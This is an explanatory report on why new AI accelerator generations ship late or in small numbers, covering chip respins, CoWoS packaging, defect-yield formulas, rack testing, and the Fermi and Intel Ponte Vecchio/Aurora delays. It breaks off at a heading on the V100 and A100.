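# Ramp delays and yield problems in new AI accelerator generations

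## From a chip design to a working rack, and the dates companies announce

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Makers often announce a new generation a year or more before customers can use it, and the first units may be late, scarce or slower than planned.

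Anyone estimating how much AI computing will exist at a future date needs a schedule for the next chip generation. The easiest one to find is the maker's own, often with a smooth rise in output assumed after the launch date. Even estimates of past output assume a smooth rise where data are thin. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its figures on chip components draws a straight line between year-end figures for packaging capacity, and notes that this assumes a smooth ramp (the rise in output from first units to full production). Even a three-month delay means billions of dollars, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

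### From tape-out to a chip that works

Designing a chip takes years. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in code, test that code, and turn it into a physical layout. Nvidia and AMD run this work themselves, while Google relies on Broadcom and Amazon's Annapurna Labs gets help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. In a step called tape-out, the designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For most leading accelerators, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

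The foundry first makes masks, patterned plates that each print one layer of the chip. A full set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. According to Wong and colleagues, first silicon typically comes back 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, and a designer can save several weeks by paying for priority wafers, known as hot lots.

The designer's engineers then put the chips on test boards, check whether they start, and look for behaviour that departs from the design. They also run chips hot, for 72 to 168 hours on average, to weed out those that would fail early. They can fix some faults by changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Others need a respin, which is a corrected version of the chip made with new masks. The first version is labelled A0. A small correction to the metal wiring gives A1, and a deeper one gives B0, which means going back through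 design and verification and usually paying for a whole new mask set.

The first version of a chip, called A0, rarely goes into production. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of chip engineers, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey covers all kinds of chips, so 5% is not a rate for accelerators. Still, respins are normal, and most design teams budget time for one or more. Schedules slip when a chip needs more respins than planned. Intel's Ice Lake server processor is an old but clear example. According to SemiAnalysis, it first powered on in December 2018, needed many new versions, and launched in April 2021.

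### Wafers, memory and packaging

Once a version of the chip works, the designer orders wafers in quantity. Wong and colleagues estimate that fabrication takes three to four months, during which each wafer passes through thousands of steps. This does not quite match their estimate of 8 to 12 weeks for first silicon, so both figures are best read as rough. After fabrication, the foundry or a contractor tests the wafers and cuts them into dies, which adds one to four weeks.

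An accelerator needs memory close to its compute dies, because a processor that can do trillions of operations a second sits idle if data reach it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the compute dies. A die can be no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, so designers who want more silicon have to join several dies in one package.

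TSMC assembles these parts using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the compute dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects to a circuit board. In CoWoS-S, the wiring layer is one large piece of silicon. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges set in an organic layer, which allows larger packages but makes the process harder.

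Epoch AI estimates production lags by counting backwards from the sale of the finished accelerator. It assumes that the completed logic wafer, which carries the compute dies, left the foundry about 10 weeks before the sale (range 8 to 14) and that the chip entered CoWoS packaging about 8 weeks before the sale (6 to 10). For HBM, it also assumes a lag of 8 weeks (8 to 16). These lags overlap, so they should not be added together. They are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12 weeks for logic, and its separate analysis of supply constraints uses roughly 16. Some of that difference may come from measuring from different points in fabrication.

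A blank wafer takes about five to six months to become a saleable accelerator if nothing goes wrong, counting fabrication and the 10-week lag that follows it.

### Why a fault found late costs a quarter or more

If engineers discover a fault in packaged chips after volume production has begun, they have to find the cause, change the layout and order new masks. The corrected chips then still face most of those five to six months. Hot lots shorten the delay. It is also shorter if the fault is confined to the upper wiring layers, because wafers that have not yet reached those layers can use the new mask. Even with every shortcut, the fix takes at least about a quarter.

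Meanwhile, the production line is full of chips with the old fault. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of partly finished goods, valued at manufacturing cost, and Epoch AI attributes most of that to GPUs. A fault that software cannot work around puts such inventory at risk, and a fault that arises earlier in the process affects more of it.

Some faults, such as a problem in how dies and memory join, only become visible once there are packages to test, however careful the earlier testing. Nvidia found this in 2024 with its Blackwell generation, which needed a mask change.

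Lost output is also hard to recover. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the following quarter. With so little spare capacity, a company that loses a quarter's output cannot simply package twice as many chips in the next one. The four designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% later in 2025, which eased the constraint just as HBM supply became very tight.

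### From package to rack

Server makers take over from here. Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and others mount the packages on boards, add processors, networking, power and cooling, and test the result. The product is increasingly a rack-scale system, which is to say a whole rack sold as one computer. Nvidia's NVL72, with 72 linked GPUs, is the main example. The rack then goes to a cloud company or AI laboratory, whose staff begin bring-up, the work of getting delivered hardware to run jobs reliably. (Chip engineers use the same word for their first tests in the lab.)

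Epoch AI's lags end when the accelerator is sold and don't include racks, networking or cooling. If a forecast uses them to predict when computing will be usable, its dates will be too early by however long assembly and bring-up take.

The electric-vehicle news site Electrek puts the time from tape-out to volume production at 12 to 18 months for an AI chip that meets automotive standards. Cars demand longer stress tests, but these take at most 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so the range is probably similar for data-centre chips. Faster design does little to shorten it. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes how OpenAI and Broadcom took their Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for this class of chip, but the wafers still had to go through the fab after that.

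### What the announced dates refer to

A company can truthfully report progress at several points between the first announcement and a working rack. Press coverage often fails to distinguish between them.

| Milestone | What has happened | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The maker has named a product and a date | A working chip |
| Sampling | Selected customers have early units to test | The final version |
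| "In production" | Wafers have at least entered the fab | Any finished units |
| First shipment | A customer has received a production unit | Quantity |
| Volume shipment | The generation supplies a tenth of its maker's accelerator revenue | Racks that run reliably |
| In use | Customers run their own jobs on it | The rest of the order |

The phrase "in production" causes the most confusion, because production takes so long. In October 2021, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that mass production on the company's 3-nanometre process would start in the second half of 2022, but that revenue would not follow until the first quarter of 2023 because the wafers would take that long to finish. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* stressed the same distinction at the time, since other outlets might call the gap a delay.

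Nvidia's Rubin generation shows how far apart the milestones can be. The chips were already in the fab by Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced at the CES trade show that the platform was in "full production", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production*. ServeTheHome (2026) pointed out that the hardware was not yet shipping, and the production ramp was not due until the second half of the year. Sampling followed in February. Some months later, at GTC Taipei, Nvidia again announced full production and said that production shipments would begin in the fall. It repeated the phrase in its results for the quarter that ended in July. Rubin's first substantial revenue came in the quarter to 25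 October 2026.

A forecaster who took "full production" in January to mean volume would have been six to ten months early. Wccftech went further with the headline *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*, although the same article had products arriving in the second half of the year. At the time, the analyst Bajarin (2026), in *NVIDIA CES 2026*, took the January event as the start of a nine-month run to launch, which was about right.

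### Measuring a slip

In this report, a slip is the time between the first date a company publicly announced for a milestone and the date it reached that milestone. Both dates must refer to the same milestone, because comparing a promised volume shipment with an actual first shipment makes almost any launch look punctual. The slip is measured from the first announced date because companies revise their schedules, and a late product can still meet a target set three months before it arrived. If the announcement gives a window, such as the second half of a year, a product that arrives on the last day of the window has not slipped.

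Volume shipment means the first quarter in which a generation supplies at least a tenth of its maker's accelerator revenue. Rubin met this threshold in its first quarter. It brought in $20 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, which is just under 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in Nvidia's results. Data-centre revenue includes more than accelerators, but the share is far enough above a tenth that this makes little difference.

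The one-tenth line is a convention, and it doesn't apply equally to all makers. For Nvidia it is now more than $10 billion a quarter, while a small company can reach it with a few racks. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for their own data centres, so estimates of units have to replace revenue for them.

### Late, scarce or slower

A date alone does not settle whether a maker met its plan. What a forecaster usually wants is the total computing delivered by some point, which is roughly

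computing delivered = sum over quarters of (units shipped × performance per unit)

and a launch can fall short on any part of this. It can be late, so that the early quarters contribute nothing. Electrek reported in 2026 that poor yield (too few working chips per wafer) on Samsung's 2-nanometre process had set Tesla's AI6 chip back by about six months. A launch can also happen on the announced day with very few units behind it. Even after Ice Lake's long-delayed launch in April 2021, volume did not arrive until the third or fourth quarter. Or the chips can arrive on time and in quantity but with lower specifications than the maker announced, such as less memory or a slower clock.

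If most of a company's chips fail at full speed, it has some choice between waiting for a respin, shipping the few that pass, and lowering the specification so that more pass. Lowering the specification extends ordinary practice. Makers routinely switch off defective parts of a die and sell the rest, and Wong and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs almost never have every processing block enabled. This isn't a shortfall as long as the announced specification already allows for the disabled blocks.

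Intel's Ponte Vecchio both arrived years late and performed far below its original targets. It was a data-centre GPU that combined 47 active dies from five manufacturing processes.

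## How yield limits output in the first months

Yield is the share of units started at a manufacturing step that come out working. A package with as many dies as Ponte Vecchio works only if nearly all of its dies and the joints between them work. Yield tends to be lowest at the start of production, when the maker also has the fewest units to sell. Because fabrication takes months, the maker can't make up for poor yield by starting extra wafers in the same quarter.

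### Defects and die size

Particles and small processing flaws land on a wafer more or less at random, and some of them ruin the circuit they land on. Call the average number of these fatal defects per square centimetre D and the area of the die A, so that the average die has AD defects. Yield depends on the share of dies with none. Imagine cutting the die into n tiny squares, each with a probability AD/n of containing a defect. If defects land independently of each other, every square is clean with probability (1 - AD/n)^n, and as the squares get smaller this approaches the Poisson yield formula:

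Y = exp(-AD)

A die of 8 square centimetres is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. If the defect density D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a die of this size has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45% of dies have none.

The Poisson formula usually underestimates yield because defects cluster. One defect is enough to spoil a die, so the same number of defects spoils fewer dies when they are close together. Course slides for UMBC's *Design Verification & Testing* give the example of a wafer with 22 dies, of which 12 work if the defects are scattered and 17 work if they are clustered.

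Engineers allow for clustering by letting the defect density vary from place to place. If it follows a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities) with mean D, then averaging the Poisson formula over that distribution gives the negative binomial formula:

Y = (1 + AD/a)^(-a)

A small value of a means strong clustering, and as a grows the formula approaches the Poisson formula. With a = 3, the die in the illustration has a yield of 49%. The US chip industry adopted this formula in its 1997 technology roadmap, according to Semiconductor Digest.

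The evidence favours some allowance for clustering but doesn't settle how much. *Yield Prediction for Integrated Circuits Manufacturing Through Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* tested both kinds of model on wafer maps from an industrial partner, and the Poisson version consistently underestimated the true yield. But *Negative binomial yield model parameter extraction using wafer probe bin map data* (1998) found many wafers with a higher a, and so less clustering, than the literature typically reports. The choice of a hardly matters for the die above, since a = 2 gives a yield of 51% and a = 10 gives 46%. It matters more when D is high, as it may be early in a ramp. The following yields are illustrations for the same 8 square centimetre die.

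| D (defects per square cm) | Average defects per die | Poisson yield | Negative binomial yield, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 4% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 20% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 45% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 67% | 69% |

In the last column, each halving of D adds roughly 20 percentage points to yield, but the early halvings increase output by a larger factor. The first multiplies the number of good dies by about 2.4, and the last by 1.4.

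The yield formulas depend only on the product AD, so halving the die's area helps as much as halving the defect density. This is one reason to build a chip from several smaller dies. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model for such designs, estimates that defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800 square millimetre chip on a 5-nanometre process. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 doesn't get this benefit, because it joins two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. This puts more silicon in each package but leaves the yield of each die as low as before.

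### Selling dies with some units switched off

The formulas so far count only perfect dies, but makers also sell imperfect ones. Nvidia's GH100 design has 144 processing blocks, but the H100 accelerator made from it uses only 132 (Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*). Nvidia disables the faulty blocks, plus enough good ones to bring the total to 12, so that every H100 has the same number in use. Dies with more than 12 faulty blocks may still qualify for a cheaper model.

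The gain can be large. Suppose the maker can spare blocks covering three quarters of the 8 square centimetre die, while a defect anywhere in the other 2 square centimetres is fatal. At D = 0.1 a die almost never has more than 12 bad blocks, so whether it is usable depends almost entirely on whether those 2 square centimetres are free of defects. With A = 2, the negative binomial formula gives a usable yield of 82%, up from 49%. If the maker can spare only half of the die, the usable yield is 69%.

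Cerebras, a company that makes a single chip out of most of a wafer, depends on this entirely. Its WSE-3 has an area of 462 square centimetres, so at D = 0.1 it would have about 46 defects, and a perfect one would essentially never occur. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) puts each WSE-3 core at 0.05 square millimetres, against 6.2 for a block of the H100, which means that Cerebras gives up far less silicon for each defect. (The H100 figure probably includes some surrounding circuitry, because 144 blocks of that size wouldn't fit on a die that one exposure can print.)

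Customers can't always use every working block on a chip. Kuruppu and colleagues tested four H100s from different regions and found that programs which group four or more blocks to share data could use only 120 of the 132 working blocks at once. They trace this to the pattern of disabled blocks, which leaves some working blocks without enough neighbours to form a group. Most programs don't use such groups and are unaffected.

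A maker usually has to announce a chip's specification before it knows the early yield. If it announces a chip with 132 of 144 blocks enabled, it is partly betting that enough dies will have at least 132 working blocks.

### What a failed package takes with it

Makers test dies before packaging them and use only those that pass, called known-good dies. Without this test, if each die had a 49% chance of working, a package with two dies would have a 24% chance of working, even before counting packaging defects. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists packaging failures in the tiny solder bumps under each die, the vertical connections through the silicon, and the wiring layer that the dies sit on.

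A package works only if every placement succeeds, so the probabilities multiply. The B200 has ten placements: two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM. If each succeeded 99% of the time, for example, about 90% of packages would work. At 97%, about 74% would. For a package with 47 dies, a 99% success rate per placement would leave about 62% of packages working.

A failed package also wastes good parts. Epoch AI assumes in its cost model of the B200 that a maker can recover neither the compute dies nor the memory from a package that fails its test. To ship 100 packages at a yield of 90%, then, the maker needs about 111 sets of dies and memory, and at 74% it needs 136. Feng and Ma write the cost of the good dies lost in this way as

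loss = cost of good dies × (1/(b^n × s) - 1)

where b is the yield of bonding one die, n is the number of dies, and s is the yield of joining the assembly to its substrate. With b at 97%, n at 10 and s at 99%, the loss comes to 37% of what the dies cost.

Failures late in assembly are the most expensive, because a fault in the last bond wastes all the work before it. *CATCH*, another cost model (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), divides the cost of everything attached so far by the yield of the current assembly step. When memory is as scarce as it was in late 2025, losing the HBM may hurt the maker more than losing the money, because replacements are hard to buy.

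Mature packaging probably does better than 99% per placement, the figure *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) assumes in its model. Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S, the established version of TSMC's process, at 95 to 99%. For a package with one GPU die and six memory stacks, even 95% implies more than 99% per placement. *Chiplet-Gym* also cites a TSMC report that tighter process control can bring bonding yield to 100%. Spare connections help too, because they let a maker route signals around a bad bond, and Liu and colleagues note that the main industry standards for linking dies already include them. Figures like 97% are more relevant to a new package design in its first months.

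Testing doesn't catch every bad die either. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* used stress-test data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors to study dies that had passed wafer testing. Dies with many faulty neighbours failed early more often than those from clean regions. Some faults that appear in a finished package or rack may therefore have already been in the die.

### Racks lose time more than hardware

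The same arithmetic applies to rack-scale systems. Suppose each of the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 has a 99.9% chance of passing its first test in the rack. Then 93% of racks have no faulty GPU. If the chance is 99%, only 48% do. Switches, cables and cooling can fail too, so the share of racks with no faults at all is lower in both cases.

These calculations assume that faults are independent, which may not be true. In the mid-1990s, Tegethoff and Chen reported that predictions based on independent faults had underestimated circuit board yield by as much as a factor of ten. If one bad batch of parts causes most of the faults, more racks will be fault-free than the formula predicts, and the rest will have several faults each.

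A technician can usually replace a failed part in a rack, which isn't possible inside a package. At 99% per GPU, the maker loses at most one GPU in a hundred, and it may be able to repair some of those. But more than half of its racks need someone to find the fault, swap the part and run the tests again. Suppose a clean rack occupies a test bay for one day and a faulty rack for three. Racks then average 1.1 days each when 93% are clean and 2.0 days when 48% are. Slightly worse GPUs therefore reduce the number of racks the same test floor can finish by about 44%.

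This makes yield worth more during a ramp than the savings on wasted parts. In an example from hard disk manufacturing in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* (1999), three extra percentage points of yield are worth about 6% of revenue and 17% of contribution (revenue less variable costs). The gain is especially large when capacity is short, because the maker could have sold each lost unit. According to the paper, minimising cost is also the wrong way to decide when to repair a faulty unit. A rack that isn't worth fixing on cost grounds may still be worth fixing if customers are waiting for it.

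### Random defects and design faults

A maker can reduce random defects with practice, by cleaning tools, adjusting settings and catching bad wafers sooner. Making more units doesn't remove a design fault, because the fault is in the masks or the package design. Every unit has it, even if only some fail as a result.

It may be useful to think of yield as a product

Y = S × R

where S is the share of units that survive any design fault and R is the share that escape random defects. As an illustration, let S be 60% and let R rise from 50% to 90% over several months. Yield rises from 30% to 54%, which looks like healthy progress, but it can never pass 60% until the designer changes the masks. With the fault fixed and R at 90%, it would be 90%.

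In the first weeks, outsiders can't easily tell a design fault from ordinary early yield trouble, since both appear as too few good units. A yield that stops improving well below the level of similar products suggests a design fault, as does news of a mask change like Blackwell's. With a design fault, output stays low for about a quarter or more, until corrected units come through the line, and then rises quickly. A forecaster who mistakes the fault for ordinary early trouble will expect a gradual recovery instead.

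Engineers can sometimes work around a fault they find during production. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes a timing problem in a chip for a particle detector. With mitigations in place, about 86% of the dies were fully functional. The team had expected at least 90%, so the problem reduced yield only slightly.

### How yields improve during a ramp

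Makers of products with short lives often begin full-scale production before they fully understand the process. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes the early part of a ramp as closing the gap between the process as written and as the factory runs it. The paper follows earlier work in assuming diminishing returns, with each halving of waste taking roughly the same effort. If yield starts at 60%, three successive halvings of waste raise yield to 80%, 90% and 95%. The first halving increases output from the same wafers by a third, while the last increases it by less than 6%.

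A maker that starts at 60% yield can't get more than 1.67 times its initial output by improving yield. When shipments grow tenfold over a year, most of the growth has to come from more wafers and packaging capacity. Yield affects output most in the first quarter or two, when it is lowest and the maker has already fixed the number of wafers.

Most estimates of the speed of learning come from memory chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of these chips from 1974 to 1992 and found learning rates averaging 20%, which in the usual definition means unit cost falls by a fifth each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output doubles quickly at first, because going from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes much less time than going from a million to two million. They also found that firms learn three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of another firm's.

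*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yield and cost, and little of it to production volume alone. It also finds that some knowledge is specific to the site where engineers developed the process, and is lost when the company transfers the process elsewhere. If this is right, a forecaster shouldn't assume that yield will rise on schedule just because wafers are going through the line.

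*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* models deliberate learning as experiments that take machines away from production. High prices early in a ramp make each experiment expensive, but early learning is also worth more than later learning because it improves every unit that follows. Running the line faster to catch up causes more defects. An accelerator maker with sold-out packaging capacity and impatient customers faces this trade-off acutely, and I don't think the theory makes clear whether it should favor experiments or production.

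Changing the process partway through a ramp sets learning back, because some of what the engineers know applies only to the old version. Intel adopted its "copy exactly" policy around 1991 for this reason. Its volume factories use the same equipment and settings as the development fab, and engineers hold back improvements until yields are high. Terwiesch and Xu report that in Intel's last ramp before the policy, yield dropped when production moved to the volume factories, while in a later ramp under the policy, it continued from the level the development fab had reached. In their model, freezing the process is the better choice when initial knowledge is low, the product's life is short, demand grows steeply and learning is difficult. AI accelerators fit that description fairly well, although most of Intel's competitors at the time preferred to keep changing their processes.

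None of this research measures accelerator packaging. Packaging yields probably follow the same general pattern, starting low and improving quickly at first and then more slowly, but the rates may differ.

### Published figures and Epoch AI's assumptions

Foundries treat yield as a trade secret, so most public figures for current processes are estimates or assumptions. Kuruppu and colleagues use 0.15 defects per square centimetre to illustrate the problem for large accelerator dies, but they didn't measure it. At that defect density, 36% of 8-square-centimetre dies would have no defects, with a = 3. Feng and Ma use 0.13 for TSMC's 7-nanometre process shortly after mass production began, a figure they inferred from public data. Both figures are plausible inputs for a model but aren't evidence about a particular product. Huawei's yields at Chinese chipmakers are even harder to establish.

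Epoch AI's component model, the most detailed public attempt to estimate accelerator yields, gives typical die yields of 50 to 85% on advanced processes, with larger dies yielding less. For CoWoS-L, the version of TSMC's packaging used in Blackwell, Epoch AI assumes that yields started low, rose after the mask change in late 2024 and improved through 2025, but stayed below those of CoWoS-S. Its separate B200 cost model uses a die yield of 40 to 70%, most likely 60%, and a packaging yield of 65 to 95%.

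Semiconductor Digest gives the yield formula in reverse, which turns a yield into a defect density:

D = (Y^(-1/a) - 1) × a/A

With a = 3 and A = 8, Epoch AI's central yield estimate of 60% corresponds to D = 0.07, and its range of 40% to 70% corresponds to D = 0.13 to 0.05. These densities are lower than those above, but the figures may be consistent because Epoch AI counts dies that pass testing, which can include dies with some blocks switched off. The true defect density could therefore be higher.

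Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that failed packages account for about $1,000 of that cost, with a range of $420 to $1,700. Each package puts $900 of compute dies and $2,900 of memory at risk, so the central estimate implies a packaging yield of about 79%, and the range implies about 69% to 90%. At reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, even the worst case has little effect on Nvidia's margin, and the lost units matter much more than the added cost.

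Yield matters less for Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips companies sold, because those start from revenue. Epoch AI uses yield only afterwards, to work out how many wafers and how much memory the chips required, or to convert the value of unsold inventory into units. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 chips in 2025 after new US export restrictions, and Epoch AI's cost model converts this to 600,000 to 700,000 units, in line with independent reports. But the H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation, with mature packaging, so this match provides little evidence about yields early in Blackwell's ramp.

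Epoch AI produces its 90% intervals from 10,000 simulations, and in its analysis of supply constraints it draws each uncertain input independently. This could make the intervals too narrow for a new product, because an immature design may have poor die yield and poor packaging yield at the same time.

Anyone who forecasts in the other direction, from wafers to accelerators, is more exposed. For a package with two compute dies,

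accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield / 2

and any error in either yield goes straight into the answer. As an illustration, take 1,000 wafers with room for 64 dies each. A forecaster who expects a die yield of 80% and a packaging yield of 90% will predict about 23,000 accelerators. If the yields turn out to be 60% and 74%, there will be about 14,200. Using the extremes of Epoch AI's B200 ranges instead, the same wafers would give anywhere from 8,300 to 21,300.

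## 2009 to 2023: late and punctual launches before Blackwell

### Fermi: a broken interconnect on a struggling process

In 2009 Nvidia had to deal with a design fault and a low-yielding process at the same time while developing Fermi, a GPU for both games and scientific computing. Fermi had 3 billion transistors and 512 cores, each more than twice its predecessor's count, and Nvidia chose TSMC's new 40-nanometre process to make it. When Nvidia presented the chip on 30 September, Shimpi (2009), in *NVIDIA's Fermi*, already called it late. Nvidia had only just received working samples, and Shimpi expected no wide availability before the first quarter of 2010.

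Huang explained the delay a year later, in an interview published as *NVIDIA CEO on the spot*. Fermi's processors communicated with each other and with memory through what he called the fabric, a dense mesh of wires with very little logic. Wires packed that closely interfere with each other, and Nvidia's models and design tools failed to predict how the chip would behave. When the first chips came back, the processors seemed to work but couldn't communicate, and Nvidia had to re-engineer the fabric. Huang blamed management more than technical difficulty. The fabric needed both chip architects and engineers who understood the physics of the wires, but they worked in separate organisations, and nobody was in charge of the part in between.

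The 40-nanometre process had yield problems of its own. TSMC's chief executive, Morris Chang, put its yield at 60% in July 2009. By October it had fallen to 40%, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC CEO Admits 40nm Yield Issues* (2009), because of poor "chamber matching", meaning that supposedly identical chambers in the factory's machines gave different results. Such problems affect large chips most. As an illustration, if Chang's figures were for a chip of 1.37 square centimetres, the size of AMD's first 40-nanometre GPU, the negative binomial formula with a = 3 would give a fall from about 21% to 8% for a chip of 5 square centimetres, slightly smaller than Fermi.

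The chip maker Altera told LaPedus (2009), in *Analysts*, that its own 40-nanometre yields were good. But Nvidia ended October several million units short across its 40-nanometre and older products, and in NVIDIA's *Q3 2010 Earnings Call Transcript* (2009) Huang estimated the lost revenue at $50 million to $100 million for the quarter. Some of the shortage came from demand, because orders had grown faster than Nvidia expected and it needed 12 to 13 weeks to turn a decision to build more into shipments. In January 2010 TSMC announced that it had fixed the chamber problem, as TechPowerUp's *TSMC Claims 40 nm Yield Issues Resolved* (2010) reported, but two months later AMD still wasn't satisfied with its yields.

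How late Fermi was depends on the starting date. Sources at graphics card makers told the trade paper DigiTimes that the launch had been planned for November 2009, then January 2010, then March. CDRinfo's *Nvidia Misses CES Launch Of The First Fermi-based GeForce Cards* repeated that report. Nvidia denied any delay, saying it had publicly promised only the first quarter of 2010 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Says Fermi Not Delayed*). It launched the first gaming cards on 26 March, five days before the quarter ended. Smith (2010), in *NVIDIA’s GeForce GTX 480 and GTX 470*, called them six months late because AMD had launched its competing cards in September 2009.

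NVIDIA (2009) promised two data-centre cards, the C2050 and C2070, for the second quarter of 2010. The C2050 began shipping in early April, but with 448 working cores instead of the full 512 Nvidia had announced. It was rated at 515 gigaflops (billions of calculations a second), down from the announced 520. The Register guessed in *Nvidia's Fermi hits flop-hungry challengers* (2010) that Nvidia had raised the clock speed to make up for the missing cores. Nvidia delayed the C2070, which had twice the memory, until the third quarter.

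Measured from the public dates, the gaming card and the C2050 did not slip, and the C2070 slipped by a quarter at most. Most of the trouble came before Nvidia had promised a date, or while it still had months to spare. A slip measured from the first announcement leaves out any delay before it, so companies that announce late look more reliable. In 2010 the interviewer asked Huang whether Nvidia's next dates, 2011 for the Kepler generation and 2013 for Maxwell, deserved more confidence. The first Kepler cards came out in March 2012 and the first Maxwell cards in February 2014.

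In mid-2009 Nvidia's data-centre line brought in about $10 million a quarter, which was less than 1.3% of the company's revenue and tiny by later standards.

### Knights Hill, Ponte Vecchio and the Aurora supercomputer

Intel's delays were much longer, and most of them affected a single customer. In 2015 Intel and Cray won a contract to build the Aurora supercomputer for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Aurora was supposed to reach 180 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) in 2018, using an Intel accelerator called Knights Hill.

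Intel announced Knights Hill in 2014 for its upcoming 10-nanometre process. According to WikiChip, delivery was planned for 2016, but delays to the process pushed it to 2017. In October 2017 it emerged that the US Department of Energy had rewritten the Aurora contract to target more than one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) in 2021. Intel cancelled Knights Hill a month later. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, reported that trouble with the chip was widely believed to have forced the contract change. Intel described the cancellation as a switch to a new design made for exascale machines.

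The new design was Ponte Vecchio, the GPU made of 47 active dies, which Intel planned to follow with Falcon Shores. In May 2020, a fact sheet from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2020) still gave 2021 as Aurora's delivery year. Each node (one of the computers that make up the machine) would have six Ponte Vecchio GPUs and two of Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processors, which were also unfinished. In July, Intel's chief executive, Bob Swan, said that problems with the company's 7-nanometre process would delay Ponte Vecchio by at least six months, according to insideHPC's *Another Intel 7nm Chip Delay*. By November, Aurora's delivery date was 2022, and insideHPC (2020) reported that Argonne's programmers were meanwhile preparing their software on a different Intel GPU.

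In August 2021 Argonne announced a smaller machine, Polaris, with AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. Fox Business' *Department of Energy, Hewlett Packard Enterprises unveil Polaris supercomputer* attributed Aurora's delay to both Sapphire Rapids and Ponte Vecchio. Ponte Vecchio was delayed again in October. In September 2022 Intel announced that it was shipping server blades (thin, rack-mounted servers) to Argonne, as insideHPC's *Aurora on Schedule?* (2022) reported, and the last blade was installed in June 2023. Delivery was 18 months late counting from the end of 2021 and more than four years late counting from the original contract, though the machine was far faster than the one first ordered. Frontier, a rival system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with AMD chips, became the first US exascale machine in May 2022, two years before Aurora passed one exaflop on the standard benchmark.

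Intel's manufacturing caused much of this. Knights Hill depended on Intel's 10-nanometre process, Ponte Vecchio on its 7-nanometre process, and Sapphire Rapids on a later version of the 10-nanometre process, and Intel struggled with all three. A company that designs chips for its own factories can't easily move a late product to another manufacturer. Intel could move part of Ponte Vecchio because the compute circuits sat on separate dies. It arranged to make those dies both in its own factories and on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Ups Aurora's Performance to 2 ExaFLOPS, Engages in ZettaFLOPS Race*. A single large die would have needed a complete redesign for TSMC.

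But splitting a chip into many dies also adds ways to be late, since a package can't ship until its slowest part is ready. If a design needs parts from five processes, each with an independent 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all five are on time is only 59% (0.9^5). Each extra type of die also needs its own engineering. Intel made one Ponte Vecchio die, which speeds up communication between the compute elements, at the Energy Department's request, and it took a year to develop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and AMD-Powered Polaris Supercomputer*. Coverage from the time was much more about the processes than about assembly, so the 47-die package may have added less to the delay than one would expect from its complexity.

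Ponte Vecchio's speed is hard to judge from its ratings. In 2022, Intel raised the GPU's peak rating from 45 to 52 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second). At 52 teraflops each, Aurora's 63,744 GPUs would have a combined peak of 3.31 exaflops, though The Next Platform warned against multiplying the rating this way. Aurora's benchmark result in 2024 was about one exaflop, less than a third of that peak. Benchmark results always fall below the peak, but usually by less.

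### The V100 and A100 arrived on time

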